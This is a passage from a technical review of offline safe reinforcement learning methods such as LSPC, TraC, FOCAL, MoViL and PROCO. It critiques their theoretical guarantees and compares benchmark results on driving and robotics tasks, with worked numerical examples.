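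The second problem is that the proof misuses a limit theorem. Let $v(s)$ be the divergence between the trained and the best policy in state $s$. The proof compares the true average $\mathbb{E}[v]$ with the average $\bar v_N$ over the $N$ recorded states. It starts from the correct claim that $\sqrt{N}\,(\mathbb{E}[v]-\bar v_N)$ converges to a normal distribution with mean zero, but its next claim, that this quantity converges to zero, would be true only if the normal distribution had no variance.

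For example, the share of heads in $n$ fair coin tosses approaches one half as $n$ grows, but its difference from one half, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, does not approach zero. With 100 tosses, the share has a standard deviation of 0.05, and multiplying by $\sqrt{100}$ gives 0.5. With a million tosses, the standard deviation is 0.0005, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$ gives 0.5 again.

Correcting this step gives a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ at best. The theorem states a rate of $N^{-(0.25+v)}$ for any $v > 0$, where $v is now just a number. Taken literally, this would allow $v = 10$, and the error would vanish almost immediately as $N$ grows. Koirala and colleagues' final sample size, proportional to $1/\chi^4$ for an accuracy of $\chi$, is consistent with the corrected rate.

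A third gap lies between the theorem and the method. The proof replaces $\mathbb{E}[v]$ with $\mathbb{E}[v]-\bar v_N$, which assumes that $\bar v_N$ is zero, meaning that the trained policy matches the best policy exactly in every recorded state. The theorem describes a learner that minimizes its divergence from the best policy in those states, but nobody knows the best policy, and LSPC instead imitates recorded actions using weights from estimated advantages. If those weights favour the wrong actions, more data wouldn't remove the resulting errors.

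### The coverage assumption that a repair would need

To repair the first step, one would have to assume that the data cover the states the best policy visits. A standard way to express this is

$$d^{\pi^*}(s) \;\le\; B\,d^{\pi_b}(s) \qquad \text{for every state } s,$$

with some finite number $B$. If $B = 10$, a state that takes up 5 percent of the best policy's time must make up at least 0.5 percent of the data. The average error in the best policy's states is then at most $B$ times the average error in the data. In the bypass example, $B$ is 99 and the data's average error is 0.01, so the limit is 0.99, exactly the true value.

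Under this assumption, the data only has to cover the best policy's states, not those of every possible policy, because the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ already allows for the trained policy drifting into other states. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues) also assumes partial coverage in its guarantee for a different offline method with constraints. The error in that result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples.

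Koirala and colleagues assume only that the dataset contains some safe samples, and suggest that with enough training a single one should in principle suffice. But one safe drive along an empty road contains no information about how to pass a lorry. If the best policy's typical states occur in only one in a million recorded steps, $B$ is about a million, and the bound is useless at any realistic sample size.

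If the other steps were also repaired, the excess cost would be at most proportional to $\sqrt{B}\,N^{-1/4}$, so keeping the same accuracy would require $N$ to grow in proportion to $B^2$. Poor coverage with $B = 99$ would require nearly 10,000 times as much data as perfect coverage. Even with perfect coverage, guaranteeing an excess of at most $C_m$ would take about $4\times10^{16}$ samples if the average divergence were $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the discount 0.99. All the DSRL datasets together contain at most about $10^8$ steps.

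A finite $B$ is also hard to verify, because nobody knows which states the best policy visits. An engineer can check whether the data include junctions, lorries and wet roads, but not whether these appear in the right proportions.

The experimental results don't depend on the theorem, because Koirala and colleagues measured the costs by running the policies in simulators. But without a valid theorem, an operator can't use those results to determine how safe LSPC will be on a new task or how much data would be enough.

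## Later latent policies with explicit limits on deviation and feasibility

LSPC's $\epsilon$ limits the coordinates of a code, but it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the recorded behaviour or how dangerous the current state is. Methods from 2026 quantify both. Zhuang, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL*, limit the distance between the policy and a model of the data. They argue that existing latent policies rely on implicit regularization and don't systematically control this distance. Keswani and colleagues adjust the range of codes based on an estimate of future danger.

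### Normalizing flows

Zhuang and colleagues use a conditional normalizing flow as their decoder. The flow is an invertible network $f_s$ that turns a code into an action given the state $s$, so each action comes from exactly one code. The codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and training adjusts the network so that the resulting actions are distributed like the recorded ones.

The reverse map gives the exact probability density of any action:

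$$\log p(a|s) = \log p_Z\big(f_s^{-1}(a)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(a)}{\partial a}\right| .$$

The first term is the density of the action's code. The second corrects for stretching, because density falls where the map spreads a small range of codes over a wide range of actions. If the flow maps a code $z$ to the steering value $0.1 + 0.2z$, a steering value of 0.3 has the code 1. The standard normal density at 1 is 0.242, and dividing by the stretch of 0.2 gives an action density of 1.21. LSPC's autoencoder provides only a lower bound on the action density.

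An invertible map also needs codes with the same number of coordinates as the action, so a MetaDrive code has two instead of LSPC's 32. This leaves no coordinates unused.

Flows had already been used in offline reinforcement learning without safety constraints. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) reports that letting the policy choose larger codes produced more out-of-distribution actions when the codes were normally distributed. It therefore trains the flow on uniform noise, which is bounded, so that the policy can use the whole latent space without clipping. *ReFORM* (2026) explains that a fixed limit on the size of a code only roughly controls how likely the action is under the behaviour policy.

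### From distances between codes to distances between actions

A more exact limit compares two distributions over codes: the prior $p$, which reproduces the data, and the latent policy $q$. The same flow maps them to two distributions over actions, $f_s(p)$ and $f_s(q)$.

Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set, stays the same:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f_s(q), f_s(p)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(q,p).$$

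Every set of actions corresponds to one set of codes, and the policy takes an action from a given set exactly when it draws a code from the corresponding set of codes. The largest difference is therefore the same in both spaces.

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It can change, but only by a limited factor:

$$W\big(f_s(q), f_s(p)\big) \le L\,W(q,p),$$

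where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the flow stretches the distance between any two codes.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the latent policy shifts the mean to 0.5. The table compares the two distributions before and after two simple flows.

| | Codes | Steering at $0.1+0.2z$ | Steering at $0.1+0.6z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
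| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The upper limit on total variation holds even if the map isn't invertible, because no decoder can increase total variation. The limit isn't useful for LSPC, because the total variation between its latent box and the 32-dimensional prior is almost 1, the highest possible value. An invertible map also gives the exact size of the shift and a latent code for every recorded action.

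Limiting total variation is useful for safety because it bounds how much the probability of any event can differ between two policies, but staying close to recorded behaviour is safe only where that behaviour was safe. If the flow takes unsafe actions 1 percent of the time in some state, a policy within 0.20 of it does so at most 21 percent of the time. If the flow takes them 60 percent of the time, the new policy must take them at least 40 percent of the time.

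Small differences also add up over an episode. Even if the flow never takes an unsafe action, a policy within 0.01 of the flow in every state could take at least one unsafe action in 99 percent of 500-step episodes.

The Wasserstein bound is weak when safe actions form separate groups. In the earlier example of an obstacle that drivers pass on either side, the abrupt decoder $0.5\tanh(10z)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so shifting the codes by 0.5 gives a bound of 2.5. The possible steering values are at most 1 apart, and the true distance is 0.19.

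Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which an invertible map also preserves. With this divergence, a policy can move its probability from one group of recorded actions to a distant one without a larger penalty for the distance. A Wasserstein penalty either keeps the policy in its original group or, if weak, lets it end up in the gap between groups. Xia and Sun show both effects in a two-dimensional toy problem. On a benchmark without safety constraints, their method solved 69 percent of a set of two-cube tasks, compared with 29 percent for the next best method.

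A drawback of the Kullback–Leibler limit is that the policy has to keep some randomness. A policy that always chooses the same code has an infinite divergence from the prior and a total variation of 1, so a total variation limit has the same drawback. The Wasserstein distance between such a policy and the prior is finite, about 0.8 for a one-number code that is always 0, so a loose enough Wasserstein limit would allow it.

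### A flow fitted to feasible behaviour

Zhuang and colleagues first fit the flow with weights that depend on feasibility. They estimate feasibility with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which FISOR also uses. They then train a second network, the latent refiner, to optimize the choice of codes within a geometric limit. They use that limit to derive upper bounds on both total variation and Wasserstein distance.

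The feasibility weights make staying close to the flow more useful, because they keep the policy near the safer part of the data instead of near all of it. But the bounds don't cover errors in the flow itself. If the flow fits the data badly or the reachability estimate favours the wrong actions, the policy stays close to a poor reference.

Zhuang and colleagues report robustly low violation rates with competitive returns. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by another group (Wang and Zhang, 2026), includes a comparison with LSPC on the 17 BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive tasks, with a cost limit of 10. The geometric control method met the limit on all 17 tasks and LSPC on nine.

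The geometric control method earned more reward than LSPC on the four BulletSafetyGym tasks where LSPC was safe, but less on the five MetaDrive tasks where LSPC was safe, in one case 0.36 against 0.87. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the distance limit and the feasibility weights, so the limit may not be what made the method safer.

### Estimating feasibility from recorded costs

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps LSPC's type of autoencoder but adds a test of danger that doesn't depend on the other actions in the state. As in FISOR, a state is feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. DSRL records costs but no signed measure of danger, so Keswani and colleagues construct one:

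$$h(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the cost is zero,} \\ 25 & \text{if the cost is positive.} \end{cases}$$

The hazard critic $Q_h(s,a)$ learns to predict the worst value of $h$ still ahead. Its training target for a recorded step is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\big(h(s),\,V_h(s')\big),$$

and FOCAL treats a state as feasible if $V_h$ is at most zero.

The large positive value of $h$ in a violation offsets the discount, which reduces the effect of distant violations on $V_h$. If a violation $k$ steps away is unavoidable, the formula gives $V_h = 26\gamma^k - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for violations up to 324 steps away. If $h$ were 1 instead of 25 in a violation, $V_h$ would be positive only up to 68 steps away.

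With the same numbers, the test can be passed despite some risk of a violation, although the definition of a feasible state allows none. Suppose an action causes a violation at the next step with probability $p$ and is otherwise harmless. The critic averages over outcomes, so with the same discount its estimate is about $25.7p - 1$, which is below zero when $p$ is less than about 3.9 percent.

FOCAL uses the two hazard estimates to decide how to train on each recorded step:

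| State | Recorded action | Training |
|---|---|---|
| feasible | feasible | imitate the action, but shift it toward higher reward |
| infeasible | infeasible | imitate the action, but shift it toward lower hazard |
| feasible | infeasible | discard the step |
| infeasible | feasible | discard the step, because the estimates contradict each other |

FOCAL differs from LSPC in two ways. It does not imitate the drivers who kept their speed behind the lorry when braking could still have prevented a collision, whereas LSPC-O imitates them if they earned more reward. When a collision is unavoidable, FOCAL is designed to reduce the violation instead of increasing reward.

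The shift comes from adding a critic's estimate to the reconstruction error. In a feasible state, the loss for a decoded action $\hat a$ is

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a),$$

where $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of reward. If the recorded steering value is 0.3, estimated reward rises by 2 per unit of steering and $\lambda_r = 0.1$, the best decoded value is 0.4. Unlike LSPC-O, FOCAL thus evaluates its reward critic on actions that may be missing from the data.

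Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on the hazard of this shifted action, but the bound is positive, so an action can satisfy it and still be infeasible. In the example, suppose the hazard estimate is −0.2 at the recorded steering value and rises by 5 per unit of steering. At a steering value of 0.4, the estimate is 0.3, so the training target is an action that is unsafe according to FOCAL's own critic. The bound is 0.5 here, so it permits this action.

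### Fewer codes near danger

At deployment, FOCAL draws its codes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation depends on the state:

$$\sigma_z(s) = \text{clip}\big(-V_h(s),\,\sigma_{\min},\,1\big).$$

If the critic predicts no danger ahead ($V_h = -1$), the standard deviation is 1 and the policy draws from the whole prior. At $V_h = -0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.5. In infeasible or nearly infeasible states, it is at its minimum, 0.1 in the experiments. LSPC's box has the same width in all of these states.

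FOCAL decodes several codes into actions, removes those with a positive hazard estimate, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest estimated hazard.

Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive scale with fixed ones on four tasks, using 16 candidate actions each time. Two of the tasks had no cost at any setting. The others had these normalized costs:

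| Task | Fixed at 1.0 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 0.1 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

On DroneRun, codes closer to the centre made the policy less safe, which supports the earlier doubt about relying on the centre of LSPC's box. The adaptive scale did better than every fixed one on both tasks, but each setting had only three training runs.

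Testing many candidates can also reduce safety. If each of 16 independent candidates has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe but passing the hazard test, at least one unsafe candidate will pass in 28 percent of decisions. FOCAL then picks that candidate if it has the highest estimated reward.

### FOCAL's results beside LSPC

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks. They set the cost limit at 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other suites, which is stricter than the benchmark's own limits. FOCAL and FISOR met the limit on all 26 tasks, and LSPC met it on 15. The table gives average normalized reward and cost.

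| Method | SafetyGymnasium (9 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |

FOCAL earns clearly more reward than FISOR in the first two suites. On the nine driving tasks, it earns about the same reward but incurs nearly three times the cost. LSPC exceeds the cost limit on six of those nine tasks, but a smaller $\epsilon$ might have reduced its cost, with some loss of reward.

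FOCAL's average cost on CarGoal2 is 0.65, which is below the limit, but one of the three training runs produced an unsafe policy. The standard deviation across runs is 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two almost none.

Another test replaced FOCAL's training objective with LSPC's weighted regression. On both tasks tested, the policy's cost then varied more during training and sometimes exceeded the limit, while the original version stayed below it. FOCAL also runs faster than FISOR, whose diffusion model needs several passes per action. It completed 1,000 steps of the walking task in 1.43 seconds, while FISOR took about 18.

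Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in every state. They found that some unsafe actions pass the hazard test and warn that too little data near the boundary between feasible and infeasible states can lead to violations or excessive caution.

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) combines a flow policy with a similar safety value and uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in that value. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to choose a safety margin that the error in a new case will exceed only with a small, known probability. The guarantee holds if the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, roughly meaning that they come from the same source, but this condition can fail when the policy takes a car to new places.

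### Checking the actions of a separate policy

MoViL, Wang and Zhang's method, trains an ordinary policy and checks each proposed action at deployment instead of building safety into a latent space.

The check relies on a series of shrinking sets. $\mathcal K_0$ contains every state without a violation, and each later set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the set before it:

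$$\mathcal K_{k+1} = \{\, s\in\mathcal K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k \text{ with probability } 1 \,\}.$$

$\mathcal K_k$ therefore contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for $k$ more steps. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, it hits the lorry during the eighth step, so the state belongs to $\mathcal K_7$ but not to $\mathcal K_8$.

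Offline, MoViL labels a recorded step 1 if it caused no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network learns the probability of a 1 in each state, and states with a probability of at least 0.1 stay in the set. Because the labels are only 0 or 1, distant danger doesn't fade as it does in FOCAL's critic. MoViL also keeps any recorded state that was followed by $k$ safe steps, even if the network's estimate is below 0.1. Otherwise, wrongly removing a state could cause the removal of the states that lead to it.

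Wang and Zhang train the policy by cloning trajectories with a cost of at most 10, using only the fifth of these with the highest returns. Each network in a second pair estimates the probability that an action leads safely into the learned set. MoViL executes the policy's action if both estimates are at least 0.99. Otherwise it compares the action with nine slightly altered versions and executes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. This fallback action doesn't have to pass the check, so MoViL can execute an action it has not certified.

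On BulletSafetyGym, the cloned policy alone had the highest reward of three versions, but its cost was close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced the reward substantially and still led to a higher cost than the full method. The cloned policy alone is similar to the control missing from TraC's experiments, which would clone only the safe trajectories with high returns.

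### What the viability theorems guarantee

Wang and Zhang prove that the exact sets shrink to the set of states from which a policy can stay safe forever, given closed sets, a bounded range of actions and continuous dynamics. They also prove that, if each action has only one possible outcome, every learned set excludes the states from which no policy can stay safe for the required number of steps, and keeps any safe region in which recorded actions stayed safe often enough.

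The second theorem requires accurate probability estimates in every state of the previous set. With a threshold of 0.1, no estimate may exceed the true probability by 0.1 or more. An engineer can't verify this in states missing from the data, where the network's output is least reliable.

Random outcomes cause a different failure. Suppose every action in some state leads to a collision 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of steps get the label 1, so the state passes the threshold of 0.1 and stays in the set. MoViL can then certify an earlier action that leads to this state. MoViL may reject every action once the car reaches that state, but by then none of them is safe.

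Wang and Zhang measured the accuracy of the learned set in a simple simulation of a car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. A numerical method can calculate the correct set for this problem.

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% |

MoViL's set is closer to the correct one overall, but FISOR makes only the harmless kind of error. The 200,000 recorded steps also covered the problem unusually well because they included extra starting points near the obstacle and steering drawn at random or at its limits. Recordings of careful drivers would contain much less information about where recovery becomes impossible.

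### Costs across the studies

MoViL met the cost limit of 10 on all 17 tasks. The published tables normalize cost by different limits, so to make the results comparable, the next table multiplies each normalized cost by its limit to give the actual cost per episode. It also lists normalized reward. For Koirala and colleagues' results, the actual cost is calculated from the average over three limits.

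| Method | Reported by | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | Koirala and colleagues | 0.54 / 3.4 | 0.72 / 5.0 |
| LSPC | Keswani and colleagues | 0.43 / 1.6 | 0.59 / 6.1 |
| LSPC | Wang and Zhang | 0.50 / 8.8 | 0.71 / 10.9 |
| FISOR | Keswani and colleagues | 0.39 / 0.5 | 0.36 / 1.2 |
| FISOR | Wang and Zhang | 0.43 / 1.7 | 0.40 / 3.8 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 0.54 / 0.8 | 0.35 / 3.5 |
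| Geometric control | Wang and Zhang | 0.52 / 0.7 | 0.42 / 1.5 |
| MoViL | Wang and Zhang | 0.56 / 0.4 | 0.58 / 0.3 |

LSPC's cost on BulletSafetyGym differs more than fivefold between two of the studies, and FISOR's cost differs about threefold in both suites. Different settings or checkpoint choices could explain this. With such variation, we can't rank FOCAL against the geometric control method on BulletSafetyGym from their costs of 0.8 and 0.7. MoViL has a larger lead on MetaDrive, with less than a tenth of FOCAL's cost and a higher reward, but only Wang and Zhang have measured it.

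## What each method needs from the data

A company training a safe policy from its own logs usually can't choose what they contain. Some logs record a cost for every step, while others only label each episode as safe or unsafe. A cautious operator may have thousands of safe episodes and almost no violations, while an early prototype's logs may have many violations and few safe episodes. TraC and LSPC depend in different ways on the type of label and the balance of safe and unsafe episodes.

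| Condition | TraC | LSPC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | a return and a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each trajectory | a reward and a cost for each step |
| Safe trajectories | needs some that are safe from start to finish | can also learn from the safe steps of unsafe trajectories |
| Violations | needs unsafe trajectories to learn what to avoid | needs enough recorded costs to train its cost critic |
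| States | learns nothing about unrecorded states | same |
| Chance | labels each trajectory by how it happened to turn out | averages over the outcomes of similar actions |
| New cost limit | needs new labels and new training | ignores the limit, so an engineer has to adjust the size of the latent box |

TraC can use simpler labels than LSPC because it needs costs only to sort the trajectories. A reviewer could instead judge whether each trajectory is safe, provided the recordings include returns. If the data lacks step costs, LSPC would first need a method such as TraCeS to infer them.

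Both methods need recordings of the states that a good policy visits. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) observes that most measures of this coverage depend little, if at all, on the reward function. One well-recorded dataset can therefore be used for several trade-offs between reward and cost. It can still fail if the best policy for a new trade-off visits states that weren't recorded. For example, recordings made entirely in the slow lane of a motorway would be of little use to an operator who decides to allow overtaking.

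### TraC and LSPC-O on the same tasks

Gong et al. and Koirala et al. both report results for 28 of the DSRL tasks. The table gives average normalized reward followed by normalized cost, calculated from each paper's own per-task results.

| Tasks | TraC | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium: six car tasks | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| SafetyGymnasium: five tasks with a speed limit | 0.74 / 1.38 | 0.77 / 0.14 |
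| SafetyGymnasium: all 11 | 0.40 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| MetaDrive | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.29 |

On SafetyGymnasium, TraC and LSPC-O earn the same reward, but TraC's cost is more than three times as high. Most of this difference comes from the swimmer and the cheetah, the two shared tasks on which TraC exceeds the cost limit. Without them, TraC averages a reward of 0.32 and a cost of 0.45, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for LSPC-O. TraC also met the limit on all eight point-robot tasks, which this comparison leaves out.

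LSPC-O has its clearest lead over TraC on MetaDrive, where it earns more reward at a lower cost on all nine tasks. On BulletSafetyGym, TraC earns more reward on five of the eight tasks, but LSPC-O has the lower cost on seven.

TraC's higher cost isn't necessarily a fault, because TraC, unlike LSPC-O, can use a looser limit to earn more reward. An operator willing to use half of the allowed cost might reasonably prefer TraC on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. On MetaDrive, TraC's extra cost brings no extra reward.

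### Results from other researchers

This comparison uses the results each group published for its own method. Keswani and colleagues also ran LSPC independently, as did Wang and Zhang, who used stricter cost limits. Because LSPC's policy doesn't depend on the limit, we can convert their costs to the benchmark's usual average over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

| Method and source | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
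|---|---|---|
| LSPC, Koirala and colleagues | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| LSPC, Keswani and colleagues | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.36 |
| LSPC, Wang and Zhang | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.64 |
| TraC, Gong and colleagues | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

In all three studies, LSPC earns less reward than TraC on BulletSafetyGym and more on MetaDrive. The studies disagree on cost. In Wang and Zhang's runs, LSPC's cost is about the same as TraC's on BulletSafetyGym and slightly higher on MetaDrive. The evidence that LSPC earns more reward on the driving tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of checkpoint, since Koirala and colleagues reportedly published the best one from each run.

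Independent runs of TraC are harder to find. The PreSa paper compares its method with TraC, but the same people developed both. Ideally, a second group would run both methods with the same seeds, limits and checkpoint selection rule.

### A risky action and a cautious one

Benchmark averages don't show how each method handles chance. Suppose each episode consists of one decision. The risky action earns a reward of 10 but causes a crash, with a cost of 1, one time in ten. The cautious action earns 5 and never causes a crash. The dataset contains 100 records of each action, and ten of the risky ones ended in a crash. The expected cost must be at most 0.05.

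If a policy takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.1p$ and its expected reward is $5 + 5p$. The best policy within the cost limit has $p = 0.5$ and an expected reward of 7.5. The recorded data has the same mixture, so plain behaviour cloning of all the data would solve the problem.

TraC first sorts the records into ten unsafe and 190 safe ones. With $x = 50$ and $y = 0$, the settings for BulletSafetyGym, the desirable group is the top half of the safe records by return, which contains 90 risky records and five cautious ones. The undesirable group is the ten crashes. The same action in the same state therefore appears 90 times as an example to imitate and ten times as one to avoid.

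How these two groups balance depends on $\eta$, the ratio of their total weights. The reference policy has $p = 0.5$, so the score of a risky record is $0.2\log(p/0.5)$ at a temperature of 0.2. If we ignore the five cautious records, the opposing pushes are equal when

$$\left(\frac{p}{0.5}\right)^{0.2} = \frac{90\,\lambda_d}{10\,\lambda_u} \approx 0.95\,\eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.5\,(0.95\,\eta)^5 .$$

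The fifth power makes the policy extremely sensitive to $\eta$. The next table includes the effect of the five cautious records and assumes that the policy can learn any value of $p$.

| $\eta$ | Probability of the risky action | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 0.00004 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.001 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.035 | 6.7 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.050 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.090 | 9.5 |

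The cost limit doesn't affect these results. Each record has a cost of 0 or 1, so every limit from 0 to just below 1 produces the same labels. The best policy would take the risky action 1 percent of the time at a limit of 0.001, half the time at 0.05 and always at 0.1, but TraC would train the same policy for all three.

With the published setting $\eta = 0.25$, TraC almost never takes the risky action. If the program inverts the ratio, as Gong and colleagues' explanation of their results implies, 0.25 acts like 4 and the probability of the risky action rises to 93 percent. The published SafetyGymnasium settings are worse here because $y = 50$ moves the other 95 cautious records into the undesirable group. The policy then learns to avoid the cautious action and takes the risky one practically every time, whichever way the program defines $\eta$, so its expected cost is twice the limit.

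Longer episodes reduce this problem. Suppose an episode contains 100 such decisions and the limit is 5. A driver who always takes the risky action exceeds the limit in about 94 percent of episodes, and one who never takes it always stays within the limit, so the labels separate the two drivers well. TraC is therefore least suited to data in which a single rare event, such as a serious collision, determines a trajectory's label. It is better suited to costs that build up from many small violations, such as motor wear.

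### How LSPC handles the same choice

LSPC's cost critic averages over the 100 risky records, so with enough training it should estimate a cost of 0.1 for the risky action and 0 for the cautious one. This is the information that TraC's labels lose. But LSPC then makes little use of it. With $\lambda = 2$, a risky record has a weight of

$$e^{-2\times 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

relative to a cautious one. A decoder that reproduced the weighted data exactly would take the risky action 45 percent of the time instead of 50. The expected cost is 0.045, which is within the limit only because the original data were already at the limit. If 80 percent of the records were risky, the decoder would still take the risky action 77 percent of the time, for an expected cost of 0.077. Getting from an even mixture down to 1 percent would require a $\lambda$ of about 46.

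The result also depends on the units of cost. If an engineer recorded each crash as 10 instead of 1 and raised the limit to 0.5, the problem would be the same, but the estimated costs would differ by 1 instead of 0.1. With $\lambda = 2$, the share of risky actions would fall to 12 percent. TraC's labels, however, stay the same when the units of the costs and the limit change together.

LSPC-O's second encoder can undo even the small shift toward caution. It weights recorded actions by their reward advantage, and with $\zeta = 2$ a difference of 5 in reward gives a risky record about 22,000 times the weight of a cautious one. The outcome then depends on where the decoder happened to place the two actions. If the latent box contains a code for the risky action, LSPC-O will take that action every time, at twice the permitted cost. Otherwise, it will always take the cautious action and earn a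 reward of 5.

Koirala and colleagues' extra rule for MetaDrive would remove the risky action, because its estimated cost of 0.1 exceeds the threshold of 0.02. If the rule also applies to the state's estimated cost, which is 0.03 with the published asymmetric error, it would remove the cautious action too, and the decoder would get no examples from this state.

A method can find the right mixture only if its training uses the limit. Chemingui and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to cost from the reward and adjust the penalty according to the limit. At a penalty of 50 per crash, the risky action is worth $10 - 0.1\times 50 = 5$, the same as the cautious one. The best policy always takes the risky action when the penalty is below 50 and the cautious action when it is above 50. The theoretical version of their algorithm returns an average over the policies found during training, so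 it can settle on an equal mix of the two. This would require accurate estimates, which brings back the difficulties of Lagrangian training.

### Recordings with few violations

DSRL contains plenty of unsafe behaviour, but real datasets may contain little because operators try to prevent violations. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the recording ends in a state that has no violation but would have led to a collision. A method trained only on costs of zero will treat this state as safe.

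Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested these conditions in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They removed all unsafe data from 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks and trained several methods on the rest, setting aside 100 unsafe samples per task for a purpose described below. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode, half the strictest limit that DSRL uses for this suite. The table shows averages over all tasks for these methods and for versions that use their own remedy, PROCO.

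| Method | Normalized reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

LSPC's formulas explain its poor result. If every recorded cost is zero, the cost critic should estimate zero for every action, and all the weights in the decoder's training equal 1. The decoder then clones the data, and the second encoder searches the cloned behaviour for reward. The results fit this explanation, since LSPC had a lower cost than behaviour cloning on nine tasks and a higher one on eight. On the cheetah task, LSPC's average cost was about 455 per episode, compared with 43 for cloning. Without that task, the two methods' normalized costs are close, at 4.6 for LSPC and 4.4 for cloning.

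FISOR fails for a similar reason. Its hazard critic is trained on data with no violations, so it classifies every state as feasible and the policy optimizes for reward everywhere.

Xue and colleagues did not test TraC, but its formulas suggest that it would fail too. With $y = 0$ and no unsafe trajectories, the undesirable group is empty, so the weighting rule gives the desirable group a weight of zero and nothing remains to train on. With $y = 50$, the undesirable group contains only safe trajectories with low returns, and the policy learns to prefer higher returns without any information about safety. If the data contained only a few violations, the policy would probably learn to avoid the peculiarities of those episodes, because each would be weighted so heavily. For example, with 1,000 desirable trajectories, five undesirable ones and $\eta = 0.25$, each undesirable trajectory has 800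 times the weight of a desirable one.

### Generating violations in a model

PROCO replaces the missing violations with simulated ones. Xue and colleagues train several networks on the safe recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the best five. Since the data contain no examples of cost, they have a large language model write the cost function from a written description of the constraint. This function is a program that classifies states as safe or unsafe. It should be stricter than the description, so that it also flags states close to a violation.

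Two checks test whether the program flags all 100 unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe recordings. In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from a hazard. The first version of the program used that distance, plus a margin around pillars, and flagged 2 percent of the safe recordings. After feedback, the second version used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 percent. The third and final version used 0.45 metres.

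PROCO then starts from recorded states and uses the prediction networks to simulate a few steps under the current policy, with some random variation in the actions. It keeps only the simulated sequences that contain a violation and uses them to train a hazard critic. The reward critic and the policy still train on the recorded data alone, with the hazard critic's estimates guiding the policy. When Xue and colleagues also trained these two networks on the simulated data, the policy stayed safe but earned much less reward.

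The strict cost function matters because errors in the simulation accumulate. It flags states near a hazard as well as those inside the danger zone, so a simulated robot reaches a flagged state in fewer steps. Longer simulations made the policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the next state was harder to predict, but simulation length made little difference in the tasks with a speed limit.

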